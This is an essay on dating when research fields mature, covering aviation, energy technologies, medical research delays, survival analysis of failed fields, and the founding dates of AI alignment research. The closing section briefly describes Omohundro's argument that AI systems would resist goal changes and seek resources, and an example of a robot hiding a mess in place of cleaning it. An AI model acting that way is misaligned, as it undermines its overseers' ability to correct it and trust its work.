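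The figure in bold best suits a forecaster who wants to know how long active research takes to produce something ordinary people can use. By 1891 Samuel Langley was also experimenting with flight in the United States, and the work continued without a long break. The DC-3 could make a profit from passengers alone, and within a few years it was carrying most American air travellers. But in 1936 about ten passengers died for every 100 million passenger-miles, ten times the limit in the last column, so 65 years is a better figure than 45 for someone who cares mainly about safety.

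The 1914 column is the weakest evidence of maturity. The St. Petersburg–Tampa Airboat Line flew across Tampa Bay for about four months and carried about 1,200 passengers, usually one at a time. None died, but by the rule of three we can infer only that the risk of death was probably below 1 in 400 per trip.

### How "handles well" became a specification

Aviation's maturity can be dated to a document published 40 years after the Wrights flew. Pilots had always wanted planes that handled well, but for most of that time nobody could tell a designer what this meant in numbers. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, the aeronautical engineer and historian Walter Vincenti says that turning that wish into a specification took from 1918 to 1943.

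He tells the early part of the story in an Invention & Technology magazine article, *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* A plane is inherently stable if it returns to steady flight after a gust without the pilot's help. Cayley and other European experimenters worked mostly with unpiloted models, which can't fly well without stability, and their successors assumed that piloted planes needed it too. Lilienthal and the Wrights cared more about control. They understood, or at least sensed, that the two conflict, because a plane that strongly resists being disturbed also resists its pilot. The Wrights' 1903 plane was unstable in pitch, apparently by accident, and from side to side, largely on purpose.

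Theory and measurement didn't settle what pilots needed. In 1911 the mathematician G. H. Bryan published a rigorous analysis of how a plane responds to a disturbance, but it was too difficult for most designers to use. Wind-tunnel tests in Britain and at MIT could soon measure how stable a design was, but not how stable it should be. Two British researchers reported the general view that a plane should be "stable, but not too stable". Meanwhile thousands of pilots learned to fly in the Curtiss Jenny, which was unstable. In 1921, after two years of flight tests, an engineer and a test pilot at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, concluded that pilots generally couldn't tell a stable plane from an unstable one and were just as satisfied with the unstable one if its controls were light.

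Opinion changed because flights became longer and landings faster, pilots had to fly by instruments in cloud, and they needed a free hand for the radio. In 1935 the designer Kelly Johnson wrote that the reasons for stability were "more or less obvious". The criterion of agreement would therefore date aviation to about 1935, eight years before the specification. That agreement didn't last, either. Engineers now design some fighters to be unstable, because such planes respond faster and automatic controls can keep them steady.

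Designers still needed numbers. Soulé's *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes* described NACA's plan to identify the qualities that could be measured, develop instruments to measure them, and collect data from existing planes as a basis for specifications. Gilruth's *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (1943) reported the results. By 1941 NACA had fully tested 16 planes of different types. Gilruth compared the measurements with pilots' opinions to find out which measurements mattered, then turned those into requirements.

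One requirement concerned how hard a pilot has to pull on the stick in a tight turn. Engineers express this in pounds of force for each additional *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. Fighter pilots found anything above 6 pounds per *g* heavy, so that became the upper limit. If the controls were too light, a pilot could overload the plane by accident, so Gilruth also required a pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the greatest load the structure was allowed to bear. For a fighter rated at 9 *g*, that meant about 4 pounds per *g*. Designers had once been told to make the controls pleasant, but now they could aim for 4 to 6 pounds per *g*.

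The comparison with pilots' opinions also showed that a requirement that might have seemed natural was unnecessary. After a disturbance, a plane can oscillate slowly, alternately gaining and losing speed. The tests showed no connection between how quickly this motion died away and how well pilots could fly the plane, so Gilruth set no requirement for it.

Even this date is debatable. Edward Warner had drawn up flying-qualities requirements for a single airliner in the mid-1930s, and Gilruth wrote his report in 1941, two years before its general publication, and expected to revise it. The specification also covers only stability and control, so the 25 years cover only that part of aeronautics, counted from when people began working on it seriously. Depending on the starting date, the history that ends with this document lasted 25, 40 or 144 years.

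### Sixteen technologies, one set of rules

A single field with hand-picked dates might be unusual. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) applied the same indicators to 16 technologies, from the steam engine to the compact fluorescent lamp. It measured the formative phase, in which people experiment with a new technology and prepare it for the mass market. This phase ends well before a technology is mature in most other senses, so the figures are better evidence of how much definitions matter than of how long maturation takes. The sample also includes only technologies that reached the mass market.

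Bento and Wilson used three indicators for the start of the phase and five for its end. The table gives the dates for stationary steam engines, which pumped water out of mines and later powered factories.

| Indicator | What has to happen | Steam engines |
|---|---|---|
| Start: first embodiment | Someone builds a significant prototype or demonstrates the technology | 1712 |
| Start: first commercial application | Someone uses it outside the laboratory or begins production | 1712 |
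| Start: first sequential commercialization | A sale begins a continuing series | 1717 |
| End: cost reduction | The cost has its largest percentage fall | 1727 |
| End: unit size | The largest unit reaches 10% of the eventual maximum size | 1748 |
| End: user adoption | The technology reaches 2.5% of its potential market | 1802 |
| End: market structure | The number of firms peaks, or falls more than 30% from its peak | 1869 |
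| End: units and capacity | The running total reaches 10% of its eventual level | 1870 (units), 1880 (capacity) |

Counting from 1717, the steam engine's formative phase lasted either 10 years or 163, depending on the indicator used. The shorter figure is hard to take seriously because it ends the phase nearly 40 years before James Watt greatly improved the engine. But it is based on a 30 percent fall in cost, which is a reasonable sign of progress, and a forecaster who had chosen that indicator in advance would have had to accept the date.

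To compare technologies, Bento and Wilson needed one indicator for the start and one for the end. They looked for indicators that matched the processes described in earlier innovation research, had data for most of the technologies, and roughly agreed with the other indicators. They chose first sequential commercialization for the start and user adoption for the end, and each lacked a date for only one technology. The 2.5 percent adoption threshold comes from research on how innovations spread, where it defines the "innovators", people willing to take a risk on something new.

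For the third test, they correlated each preferred date with the average of the other candidate dates across the technologies. The correlation was 0.93 for start dates and 0.95 for end dates. These correlations are weaker support for the preferred dates than they seem. If one indicator always came 50 years after another, the two would correlate perfectly, but switching between them would change every duration by 50 years. The technologies also span almost three centuries, so the dates of any two events in a technology's history will tend to correlate strongly. Theory and the availability of data are better reasons for choosing the preferred dates.

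With the preferred pair of start and end indicators, the formative phase lasted 22 years on average and ranged from 4 to 85. Measured from the earliest start indicator to the latest end indicator, it averaged 75 years and ranged from 4 to 168. Without the steam engine, the 22-year average falls to about 18.

The longer figure is an outer bound and shouldn't be quoted as a rival estimate. It uses the earliest start and the latest end for each technology, so it mixes definitions. For example, the latest end for wind power is the year its cost fell most, while for jet aircraft it is the year when the number of manufacturers had fallen sharply.

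Even a single consistent rule can come close to the outer bound. Bento and Wilson's appendices give dates for both the first embodiment and 10 percent of eventual capacity for 13 of the technologies. The average time between the two is 76 years, and the outer bound for the same 13 averages 77. A forecaster could therefore get an answer more than three times as long as the preferred one without mixing definitions.

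The preferred pair also gives durations close to the shortest the indicators allow. For every technology with a date for first sequential commercialization, that date is the latest of the start dates. For the 14 technologies whose published durations can be reconstructed from the appendices, the average is about 16 years from the latest start to the earliest end, 23 with the preferred pair, and 80 at the upper bound. Bento and Wilson report the upper bound but no lower one, so 22 years looks closer to the minimum than it is.

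### How much is due to the start and how much to the end

For any one technology, the extra years at the outer bound divide exactly into two parts:

outer bound − preferred duration = (preferred start − earliest start) + (latest end − preferred end)

The table applies this to four technologies and to the average of the 14. It leaves out natural gas power, whose published outer bound doesn't match its dates in the appendices, and an oil-refining process that has no date for the preferred start.

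| Technology | Preferred duration | Added by the earliest start | Added by the latest end | Outer bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary steam engines | 85 | 5 | 78 | 168 |
| Wind power | 15 | 90 | 10 | 115 |
| Jet aircraft | 7 | 13 | 20 | 40 |
| Nuclear power | 13 | 3 | 6 | 22 |
| Average of 14 technologies | 23.0 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 80.3 |

Earlier starts account for 46 percent of the added years, and changes in the end date account for the other 54 percent. Wind power and electric bicycles supply 169 of the 372 years added by earlier starts. Without those two technologies, the end date accounts for about two-thirds of the total. Bento and Wilson (2014), in *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies*, also found the end of the phase harder to determine than the start.

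Wind power, like Mendel's paper, went through years of neglect, though some use continued. Inventors built turbines that generated electricity in the late 1880s, but Bento and Wilson date the start of the formative phase to 1977, when Danish firms began selling modern turbines in series. They describe the earlier uses as isolated, which is debatable because around 120 Danish rural power stations had a wind turbine by 1918. The 15-year figure is therefore best understood as the length of the modern turbine industry's formative phase, which could draw on decades of earlier experience.

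For nuclear power, by contrast, the choice of definition changes the duration by at most nine years. An experimental reactor in Idaho first produced electricity in 1951, a Soviet plant began supplying power in 1954, and the technology passed the adoption threshold in 1967 and 10 percent of its eventual capacity in 1973. The range is small because governments pushed the technology through these steps so quickly. Definitions matter most for technologies that developed slowly or intermittently, which also raise an average the most.

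Dating technologies from their invention, which isn't one of the three start indicators, would also lengthen the durations. In their 2014 report, Bento and Wilson list 13 technologies that took an average of 28.5 years to go from invention to first production or use. Steamships took 102 years. They also cite research on 30 product innovations in the United States, which took about 30 years to reach the market after their invention and another 14 before sales took off. Counting from invention instead of first sale therefore lengthens the time to take-off from 14 years to about 44.

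For a forecast, though, the end date matters more than you would expect from the 54 percent. An earlier founding rule usually adds years to the young field's age as well as to past durations, so much of its effect cancels out. A later maturity criterion lengthens past durations without changing the young field's age, so if it adds 31 years to those durations, it also adds 31 years to the estimated time remaining.

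This cancellation works only if the founding event has happened in the young field. In 2016 Bento and Wilson thought it debatable whether carbon capture and storage had begun its formative phase, because nobody had yet sold industrial-scale systems in series. Yet a Norwegian project had been storing carbon dioxide under the North Sea since 1996. The technology was therefore at least 20 years old if counted from that project, but had no age to subtract under the preferred rule, which counts from the first sales in series.

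The definitions also have a larger effect than the factors Bento and Wilson set out to study. They found that the formative phase averaged 17 years for technologies that could easily replace existing ones, such as grid-connected wind turbines, and 31 years for those that needed new infrastructure or new habits. That 14-year difference is plausible, but they assigned technologies to these groups by judgment, and the result passes only a lenient statistical test. The gap between their preferred average and their outer bound is 53 years. A forecaster who takes a figure for "easy" technologies from one study and a figure for "hard" ones from another could easily mistake a difference in definitions for a difference between the technologies.

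### Three routes to 17 years

Agreement between studies can be misleading too. People who write about medical research often say that evidence takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that measured delays between research and its use. Three of the papers found a delay of 17 years, but they measured different things.

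| Study | Stretch measured | What the 17 years are |
|---|---|---|
| Balas and Boren (2000) | Original research to use in practice | A total of average delays at separate stages |
| Grant and colleagues (2003) | Four generations of papers leading to advances in the care of newborns | The middle of a range from 13 to 21 |
| Wratschko (2009) | Discovery of a drug to its sale | The top of a range from 10 to 17 |

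Wratschko's central figure was 12 years, so 17 years is less well established than the three results alone suggest. The 10-to-17-year range is also compatible with a much longer delay before doctors use a drug routinely. Grant and colleagues measured how far back a chain of citations went, which depends partly on the decision to stop after four generations.

Balas and Boren's total is also less precise than it looks. They added findings from studies of separate stages, including one that had found a delay of 6 to 13 years. When Morris and colleagues included that range, the total became 17 to 23 years. Adding up stages is sensible when nobody has followed the same cases from beginning to end, but the total should reflect the uncertainty of every stage.

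Morris and colleagues wondered whether the agreement was a coincidence. They suggest that long delays are hard to measure because citation indexes, other records and people's memories cover only a limited period. This would cap the estimates and bring their averages closer together. If so, other studies that rely on similar records might also find about 17 years, and their agreement would be weak evidence of the true delay. The median for drugs, measured from an early stage in the literature on each drug's target, is 36 years, more than twice as long.

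Unlike the energy data, the review can't show how much of the spread comes from the choice of start and how much from the choice of end. The papers differ in subject and method as well as in the events they use, and few report enough dates to recalculate the results. Many measured time to publication, which is easy to date, and only one followed research all the way to its use in practice. The end of the process isn't always clear, either. Doctors gave heart-attack patients the drug lidocaine as a preventive measure for 25 years without evidence that it worked, so widespread use would have been a poor sign that the research had succeeded.

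There is also often wide variation behind the averages in these papers. For one stage, from the first description of a treatment to its first specific use, the middle half of cases took between 0 and 221 years, so no typical figure would be much use to a planner.

The delay assumed between research and its health benefits can change a funding decision. Morris and colleagues describe an estimate of the return on British research into heart disease. The health benefits were equivalent to a return of 9 percent a year with an assumed delay of 17 years, 13 percent with 10 years, and 6 percent with 25 years. A funder that required 8 percent would support the research if it assumed a 17-year delay and reject the same research if it assumed 25 years.

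### Reporting the table

A forecaster should publish the whole table, mark the preferred cell and explain how that choice suits the decision the forecast is meant to inform. For example, a forecaster might count to the first routine use because the funder wants results that ordinary engineers can apply. Being near the middle of the table is not a good reason to prefer a figure. The 12 cells of the aviation table average 73 years, but that average doesn't measure the time between any two events in the history of flight.

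For aviation, the report could read: "Aviation took 45 years to mature, counting from 1891, when sustained gliding experiments began, to 1936, when the DC-3 entered service. Other defensible definitions give between 11 and 157 years. Changing the founding event can move the answer by up to 104 years, and changing the maturity criterion by up to 42."

With several past fields, each cell should hold the average for one pair of definitions, along with the number of fields that have both dates. That number matters because missing dates change the sample. The 76-year average for energy technologies comes from 13 cases and the 22-year average from 16, so a careful comparison would use only the cases they share. (Here it makes little difference, since the preferred pair averages 23 years for the 13.)

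The forecaster should then turn the table of durations into a table of remaining times by subtracting, in each row, the young field's age counted from that row's founding event. If the event hasn't happened yet, the row stays blank. If all the remaining times fall on the same side of the funder's deadline, the forecaster doesn't need to settle which definition is best. If they fall on both sides, the table shows which definition the decision depends on, and the forecaster can focus on defending that one.

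## Counting the fields that failed or never finished

A table of how long fields took to mature can only include fields that matured, because the others have no maturity date. A forecaster can use the average to see how long successful fields took, but not to estimate the chance that a new field will succeed. The average is also usually too short, because the slowest fields haven't matured yet and so are missing from the table.

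### How successes fill the sample

Survivorship bias usually enters when someone chooses which fields to list. Textbooks are the easiest source, but they cover what worked, so a list based on them will include genetics and leave out phrenology. Yet phrenology, the attempt to read people's characters from the shape of their skulls, had a society in Edinburgh from 1820 and a journal from 1823. If a first society or journal can mark the founding of genetics, it can do the same for phrenology. People leave phrenology out because they now call it a pseudoscience, which is a judgment about how the field turned out.

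A failure can also disappear between two versions of the same study. Bettencourt and Kaiser's 2015 article left out cold fusion, the only field that had failed their co-authorship test. The omission hardly matters for describing how networks form, but a success rate calculated from the later list would be 100 percent.

Other samples exclude failures by design, including those in the studies of approved drugs and of arXiv subjects past their peak. Any criterion that people can apply only after a field has succeeded also excludes failures.

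Memory can also bias a list in the opposite direction, making the typical wait look too long. Most people can easily name fusion power as a slow field. Quick successes are harder to recall because they soon become ordinary techniques, and people don't think of them as fields. Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of 1895, and doctors were using them on patients early in 1896, but a list of famous struggles would leave out medical X-rays.

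### Six finished technologies out of fourteen

In *Software Technology Maturation* (1985), Redwine and Riddle produced the 15-to-20-year figure that Shaw and Clements later compared with the history of software architecture. They used case studies by experts to record when several software technologies entered each of six phases. The table shows the phases and where the technologies stood in 1985.

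| Phase | What happens | What moves a technology to the next phase | Technologies in this phase in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | People investigate ideas and problems | A key idea or a clear statement of the problem | None |
| 2. Concept formulation | People discuss ideas informally and solve parts of the problem | A paper or demonstration with a clear solution | None |
| 3. Development and extension | People try the technology and extend it to the whole problem | A usable version | Software metrics; a Defense Department development standard |
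| 4. Internal enhancement and exploration | The developers use it on real problems and write training materials | Use outside the developers' group | Knowledge-based systems |
| 5. External enhancement and exploration | Outsiders do the same | Substantial evidence of its value | Formal verification; abstract data types; development methodology; cost models; the Software Requirements Engineering Methodology |
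| 6. Popularization | Vendors sell finished versions and use spreads | | Compiler construction (entered in 1975); Air Force Regulation 800-14 (1975); structured programming (1976); Unix (1982); software engineering (1983); Smalltalk-80 (1983) |

Later accounts disagree about whether there were 14 or 17 technologies. Pfleeger (1998) lists 17 names in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*. Locklear (2019) gives both numbers in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, but her phase-by-phase account names 14. Three of Pfleeger's names look like headings for other items on her list. For example, "software development and acquisition standards" comes just before two such standards. So 14 is almost certainly correct.

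Time to maturity averaged 17 years and ranged from 11 to 23. Pfleeger describes this as the time from concept formulation to the point where popularization could be considered. Locklear starts the 23-year case one phase earlier, at basic research. The endpoint is also earlier than "widespread use" suggests, because Redwine and Riddle had separate milestones for a technology reaching 40 percent and 70 percent of its community. They also found that a technology took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available after it was developed.

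A technology can become popular without working especially well. Shin (2003), in *A Maturity Model of Evaluating Requirements Specification Techniques*, objects that the six phases measure how many people use a technology, and that people may use it only because they have nothing better. Its popularity also may not last. According to Pfleeger, by the late 1990s organizations had given their programmers computer-aided software engineering tools that were no longer on the market.

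Only six of the 14 technologies had reached the last phase, so the 17-year average can describe only those six. The other eight hadn't necessarily failed, but they were still unfinished. Abstract data types, for instance, entered the second phase in 1972, when David Parnas published his idea of information hiding. Counting from then, they had been maturing for 13 years by 1985. Statisticians would call this a censored case, because observation stopped before the technology matured and we know only that the process takes more than 13 years.

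The effect of the eight unfinished technologies on the estimate depends on how old they were in 1985. Suppose the six finished ones took 11, 14, 16, 18, 20 and 23 years to mature (invented figures that match the reported average and range). Their median is 17. If the other eight were all 15 years old, including them by the method explained below would raise the median only to 18. If they were all 21, it would rise to 23. If they were all 25, the median could not be estimated, because fewer than half of the technologies would have matured by the oldest age in the data. Most of the 14 technologies dated from the 1960s and 1970s, so all three ages are possible.

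Redwine and Riddle listed six conditions as critical, including a clearly recognized need, committed managers and proper training, because some technologies that lacked them had failed. But their 17-year average doesn't include a failure rate. Using it as a base rate for a new field also goes against their warnings that they had too few cases to establish a typical time, and that predicting one technology's timeline from others would be difficult or even impossible.

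### Ten fields, step by step

In 1958, Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method for handling censored cases. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study. A forecaster can apply it to scientific fields by measuring the time until a field matures instead of the time until a patient dies.

In an invented example of ten fields, five matured, after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years. Researchers abandoned two, after 12 and 22 years. The other three, now 18, 40 and 60 years old, have neither matured nor been abandoned.

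The median for the five mature fields is 20 years, but that ignores half the sample. Treating all ten numbers as durations gives a median of 21, which is also wrong because it assumes that the 60-year-old field matured this year. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each unfinished field for as long as someone observed it, and then leaves it out:

share not yet mature = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every year in which a field matured

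Here *d* is the number of fields that matured in that year, and *n* is the number "at risk", meaning fields still under observation that had not matured before that year.

At year 10, all ten fields are at risk and one matures, so 90 percent are not yet mature. One field leaves the count at year 12 because researchers abandoned it. Eight are at risk at year 15, when another matures, and the share falls to 90 percent × 7/8, or 79 percent. The open field, aged 18, then drops out because nobody knows what will happen to it after that age. Six are at risk at year 20, when a third matures, and the share falls to 79 percent × 5/6, or 66 percent. After the second abandoned field leaves, four are at risk at year 25, when a fourth matures, and the share falls to 66 percent × 3/4, or 49 percent.

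The median is year 25, the first year in which the estimated share of fields not yet mature is 50 percent or lower. One more field matures at year 30, when three are at risk, which lowers the share to 33 percent. The share stays there through year 60 because no field in the sample matures after year 30.

This calculation treats abandoned fields as if observation of them had simply stopped. The alternative is to assume they will never mature and so keep them in the at-risk count permanently. The table compares the two methods.

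| Year in which a field matured | At risk, with abandoned fields censored | Not yet mature | At risk, with abandoned fields never maturing | Not yet mature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 10 | 90% |
| 15 | 8 | 79% | 9 | 80% |
| 20 | 6 | 66% | 7 | 69% |
| 25 | 4 | **49%** | 6 | 57% |
| 30 | 3 | 33% | 5 | **46%** |

If we assume that abandoned fields never mature, the median time to maturity is 30 years, and about 46 percent of fields are still not mature at year 60. The Aalen–Johansen estimator, a more formal method for outcomes that rule each other out, gives nearly the same result. It estimates that at year 60, 55 percent of fields are mature, 22 percent are abandoned and 23 percent are still open.

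### Which median to use

The 20-year median describes the fields in this sample that have matured so far. A historian can use it to compare successes, but it may mislead a forecaster, even about a new field that is sure to succeed. The open fields aged 40 and 60 may still mature, and if they do, they will have taken longer than any field in the table.

The 25-year median estimates how long a field takes to mature if people keep working on it. It relies on the assumption that the abandoned fields had about the same prospects as fields of the same age that continued. That assumption is reasonable if a war or an unrelated budget cut ended the work, but not if researchers gave up because the work was going badly. If it holds, a funder prepared to support a field for as long as it takes would want this figure.

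A government that wants to know when it will have usable results should use the 30-year median, because it includes the risk that researchers abandon the field. That median is also the right choice for fields that researchers abandoned because the central idea was wrong. If a sample includes both fields that lost their funding and fields that were refuted, the forecaster can censor the unfunded fields and count the refuted ones as never maturing.

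Researchers sometimes return to abandoned work. In 1890, anyone who had heard of Mendel's work would have recorded it as abandoned. So a forecaster needs a rule for when silence counts as abandonment, and should correct the record if the work resumes.

These medians are also fragile because they are based on only ten fields. By the usual formula for the uncertainty of a Kaplan–Meier estimate, the 95 percent range around the 49 percent at year 25 is about 12 to 86 percent. The median can change even if no more fields mature. In eight years, the open field now aged 18 will be 26 and will count as at risk at years 20 and 25, which alone would move the 25-year median to 30. Leaving the two quickest successes off the list would also move it to 30, so omitting successes can affect the median as much as omitting failures.

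A forecaster should again compare a new field that is already 15 years old only with fields that had not matured by that age. The successful fields that took longer than 15 years matured at a median age of 25, which leaves 10 years to go. Restarting the Kaplan–Meier calculation just after year 15 gives a median of 30, which leaves 15.

### Fusion power and cold fusion

Physicists are still trying to get useful power from controlled nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. Lyman Spitzer started a programme at Princeton in 1951, when British and Soviet physicists were also working on the problem. The field is 75 years old in 2026 if counted from then, or 80 if counted from 1946, when George Thomson and Moses Blackman applied for a patent on a fusion reactor.

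Whether fusion has matured depends on the criterion. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. A forecaster who counts the first working demonstration could record a finished duration of 71 years. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to produce that light. If the criterion is a plant that regularly supplies electricity to customers, fusion hasn't matured, and the entry should be "more than 75 years". Under the schedule adopted in 2024, ITER, the international reactor being built in France, won't begin running on its full fuel mixture until 2039, and it isn't designed to generate electricity. Some private companies have promised to deliver electricity much sooner.

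Cold fusion has a much shorter history. On March 23, 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode had produced more heat than chemistry could explain. They attributed the extra heat to fusion. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and that November a US Department of Energy panel found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would lead to a useful source of energy. Utah's National Cold Fusion Institute closed in 1991.

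Most researchers had therefore abandoned cold fusion within about two years, but a small group never stopped. A team that Google funded from 2015 reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of the effect. In 2023 a US energy research agency awarded $10 million to eight projects to test the idea again. If a field counted as abandoned only when all work on it stopped, cold fusion would still be an open field, aged 37, which would be misleading. A better rule would count a field as abandoned once the remaining group fell below a set size.

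Adding these two cases to the ten invented fields shows how much the treatment of failures can matter. Fusion power, still not mature after 75 years, raises the Kaplan–Meier median from 25 to 30 years. Cold fusion has no effect if it is censored at two years, because it leaves the count before any field matures. Even a hundred such failures would not change the estimate. But if cold fusion and the two invented abandoned fields count as never maturing, 56 percent of the 12 fields are still not mature after year 30, so there is no median. Cold fusion should be counted as never maturing, since most researchers left it because they thought the effect wasn't real.

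### Models that explain the differences

Kaplan–Meier gives a single curve for the whole sample. A forecaster who wants to know why some fields finish sooner can use a hazard model, which estimates how a field's characteristics affect its chance of maturing in the next year, given that it hasn't matured yet. In the ten-field example, that chance is one in four at year 25 if abandoned fields are censored. Like Kaplan–Meier, hazard models can use censored cases.

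In *Time to get ready*, Bento, Wilson and Diaz Anadon (2018) applied hazard models to the formative phases of 15 energy technologies, a set much like the 16 in Bento and Wilson's earlier work. Ease of replacing an existing technology shortened the phase more than prices or installed capacity did. Formative phases were also long when a technology spread to new markets, with signs of acceleration only in the regions that adopted it last. This is a reason not to assume that a later field will develop faster because it can follow an earlier one's example.

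But these technologies had all spread in their first markets. A hazard model fitted to such a sample can help explain why some succeeded faster than others, but it can't estimate how often technologies fail.

### Building a list that includes failures

The best way to avoid counting only the fields that succeeded is to start from a list made when the fields were young. In 2001, for example, MIT's magazine *Technology Review* named ten emerging technologies. They included biometrics, which is now routine on phones, and brain–machine interfaces, which are still mostly in trials. The list also included aspect-oriented programming, a way of "untangling" computer code that few forecasters would think of today. The editors picked technologies that looked promising, so the list can't represent every new idea, but they didn't know which ones would succeed.

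1. Choose a source from the founding period, such as a funding agency's list of new programmes, an index's new subject headings or a directory of new journals. Prefer one that covers everything above a stated size to one that picks favourites.
2. Take every entry, or a random sample if there are too many. Don't remove an entry because it now looks silly or too small to be a field.
3. Add a rule for abandonment to the founding rule and the maturity criterion before looking up what happened. It might be "fewer than two independent groups published on the problem in the past ten years."
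4. Follow every entry to the same closing date. Record whether it matured, was abandoned or is still open, along with the year and, for abandoned fields, the reason. If two fields merged, follow the original problem under its new name.
5. Allow for fields that were already some years old when the list appeared. A field that was six at that point should join the at-risk count only from year six, because if it had failed at three, it wouldn't have been on the list.
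6. Report the number of fields with each outcome, the median with abandoned fields censored, and the median with them counted as never maturing. If fewer than half have matured, report the share that matured by a few useful ages, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, instead of a median.

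## When alignment research began, and what each date implies

Alignment research is between 10 and 66 years old, depending on which event counts as its founding. The table lists the main candidates, with ages as of December 2026.

| Event | Type of founding event | Year | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norbert Wiener's article on automation | First statement of the problem | 1960 | 66 |
| I. J. Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines | First statement of the problem | 1965 | 61 |
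| Eliezer Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute | First institution | 2000 | 26 |
| Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" | First lasting result | 2008 | 18 |
| Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Start of rapid growth | 2014 | 12 |
| Researchers start using the name "alignment" | Naming | 2014 | 12 |
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Start of sustained experiments | 2016 | 10 |

### What each candidate did

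In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that learning machines might act too fast for people to correct them. Checkers programs could already beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy. He therefore argued that people who can't interrupt a machine should make sure its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". This is recognizably the alignment problem, though Wiener proposed no method for solving it. He also mentioned Samuel Butler's 1863 prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Dating the field from that prediction would make it almost a century older.

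Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is a weaker candidate. Good argues that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". But most of the paper is about how to build such a machine, and Good claims in its first sentence that human survival depends on building one soon. He mentions control only in passing, when he calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

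The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was the first organization devoted to alignment. Yudkowsky originally wanted it to build safe advanced AI, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023). The institute later turned to the safety problems that such AI would cause, but Burden and colleagues couldn't tell when. Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

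Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to that goal. Researchers still use the idea, so it is a reasonable choice for the first lasting result. However, Burden and colleagues describe Ben Garfinkel's objection that even if most possible AI systems would seek power, the ones people choose to build might not, just as most possible aeroplane designs have some windows open but nobody builds planes that way.

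Other researchers would date the field from a later result. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defined value alignment mathematically, as a game in which a robot tries to maximize a human's reward without knowing at first what the human wants. In *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, Guzey saw no practical progress on the field's main problem until 2022, when Collin Burns and colleagues published a method for finding out, without human labels, what a language model treats as true. Guzey was asking when the field got its first good result on evaluating systems that people don't understand, and he credited earlier researchers with more "down-to-earth" work on training models with human feedback. Alignment would be four years old if that first result marked its beginning.

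Bostrom's *Superintelligence* mostly collected existing arguments, including his own. Burden and colleagues date the modern era of the field from shortly after it appeared, when the book's publicity and the success of deep learning brought in researchers and money. Two years after the book, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which turned concerns about AI into five problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on. Two of them could arise with a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. The other three were supervising a system when human feedback is limited, letting it explore safely, and making it cope with conditions unlike those in its training.

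Dating the field by its institutions gives a similar date. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) dates the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to August 2016, and the Future of Life Institute reports that the center's director, Stuart Russell, had received more than $5.5 million to start it. Dating the field by its first dedicated conference would still have been impossible in 2021, when *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) noted that the field didn't have one.

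### Where the name came from

The name is unusually easy to date, although nobody seems sure who coined it. Russell used "value alignment problem" in *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay published on November 14, 2014. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant reports that MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on October 23 of that year and had changed to "aligned AI" by November 20. The same participant remembers Russell suggesting the term to MIRI, but another asked Russell at an event, and he said he hadn't coined it.

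The programme of AAAI's 2002 symposium *Safe Learning Agents* includes a paper called "User-Agent Value Alignment", but few people ever cited it. A commenter in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* thinks the name caught on in 2018, when a newsletter and then a research forum adopted it. The naming rule could therefore give 2002, 2014 or 2018.

### What the growth data show

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) provides the newest counts. It used a language model to identify AI safety papers by title and abstract among all those accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. AI safety is a somewhat broader category than alignment.

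| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (two of the three conferences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 9 | 26 | 31 | 48 | 101 | 370 | 744 | 999 |
| Share of all papers | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% |

The number of papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, so a rule based on rapid growth could make the field two years old, which is hard to believe. The counts leave out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears. In 2019, five of the nine papers had support from a known safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 that the project could check in 2026, so the jump mostly reflects other machine-learning researchers taking up the subject.

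Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found similar growth at ten conferences, from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Their confirmation isn't very independent, because 59 percent of the papers they studied come from the same three conferences and they also used a language model to classify them.

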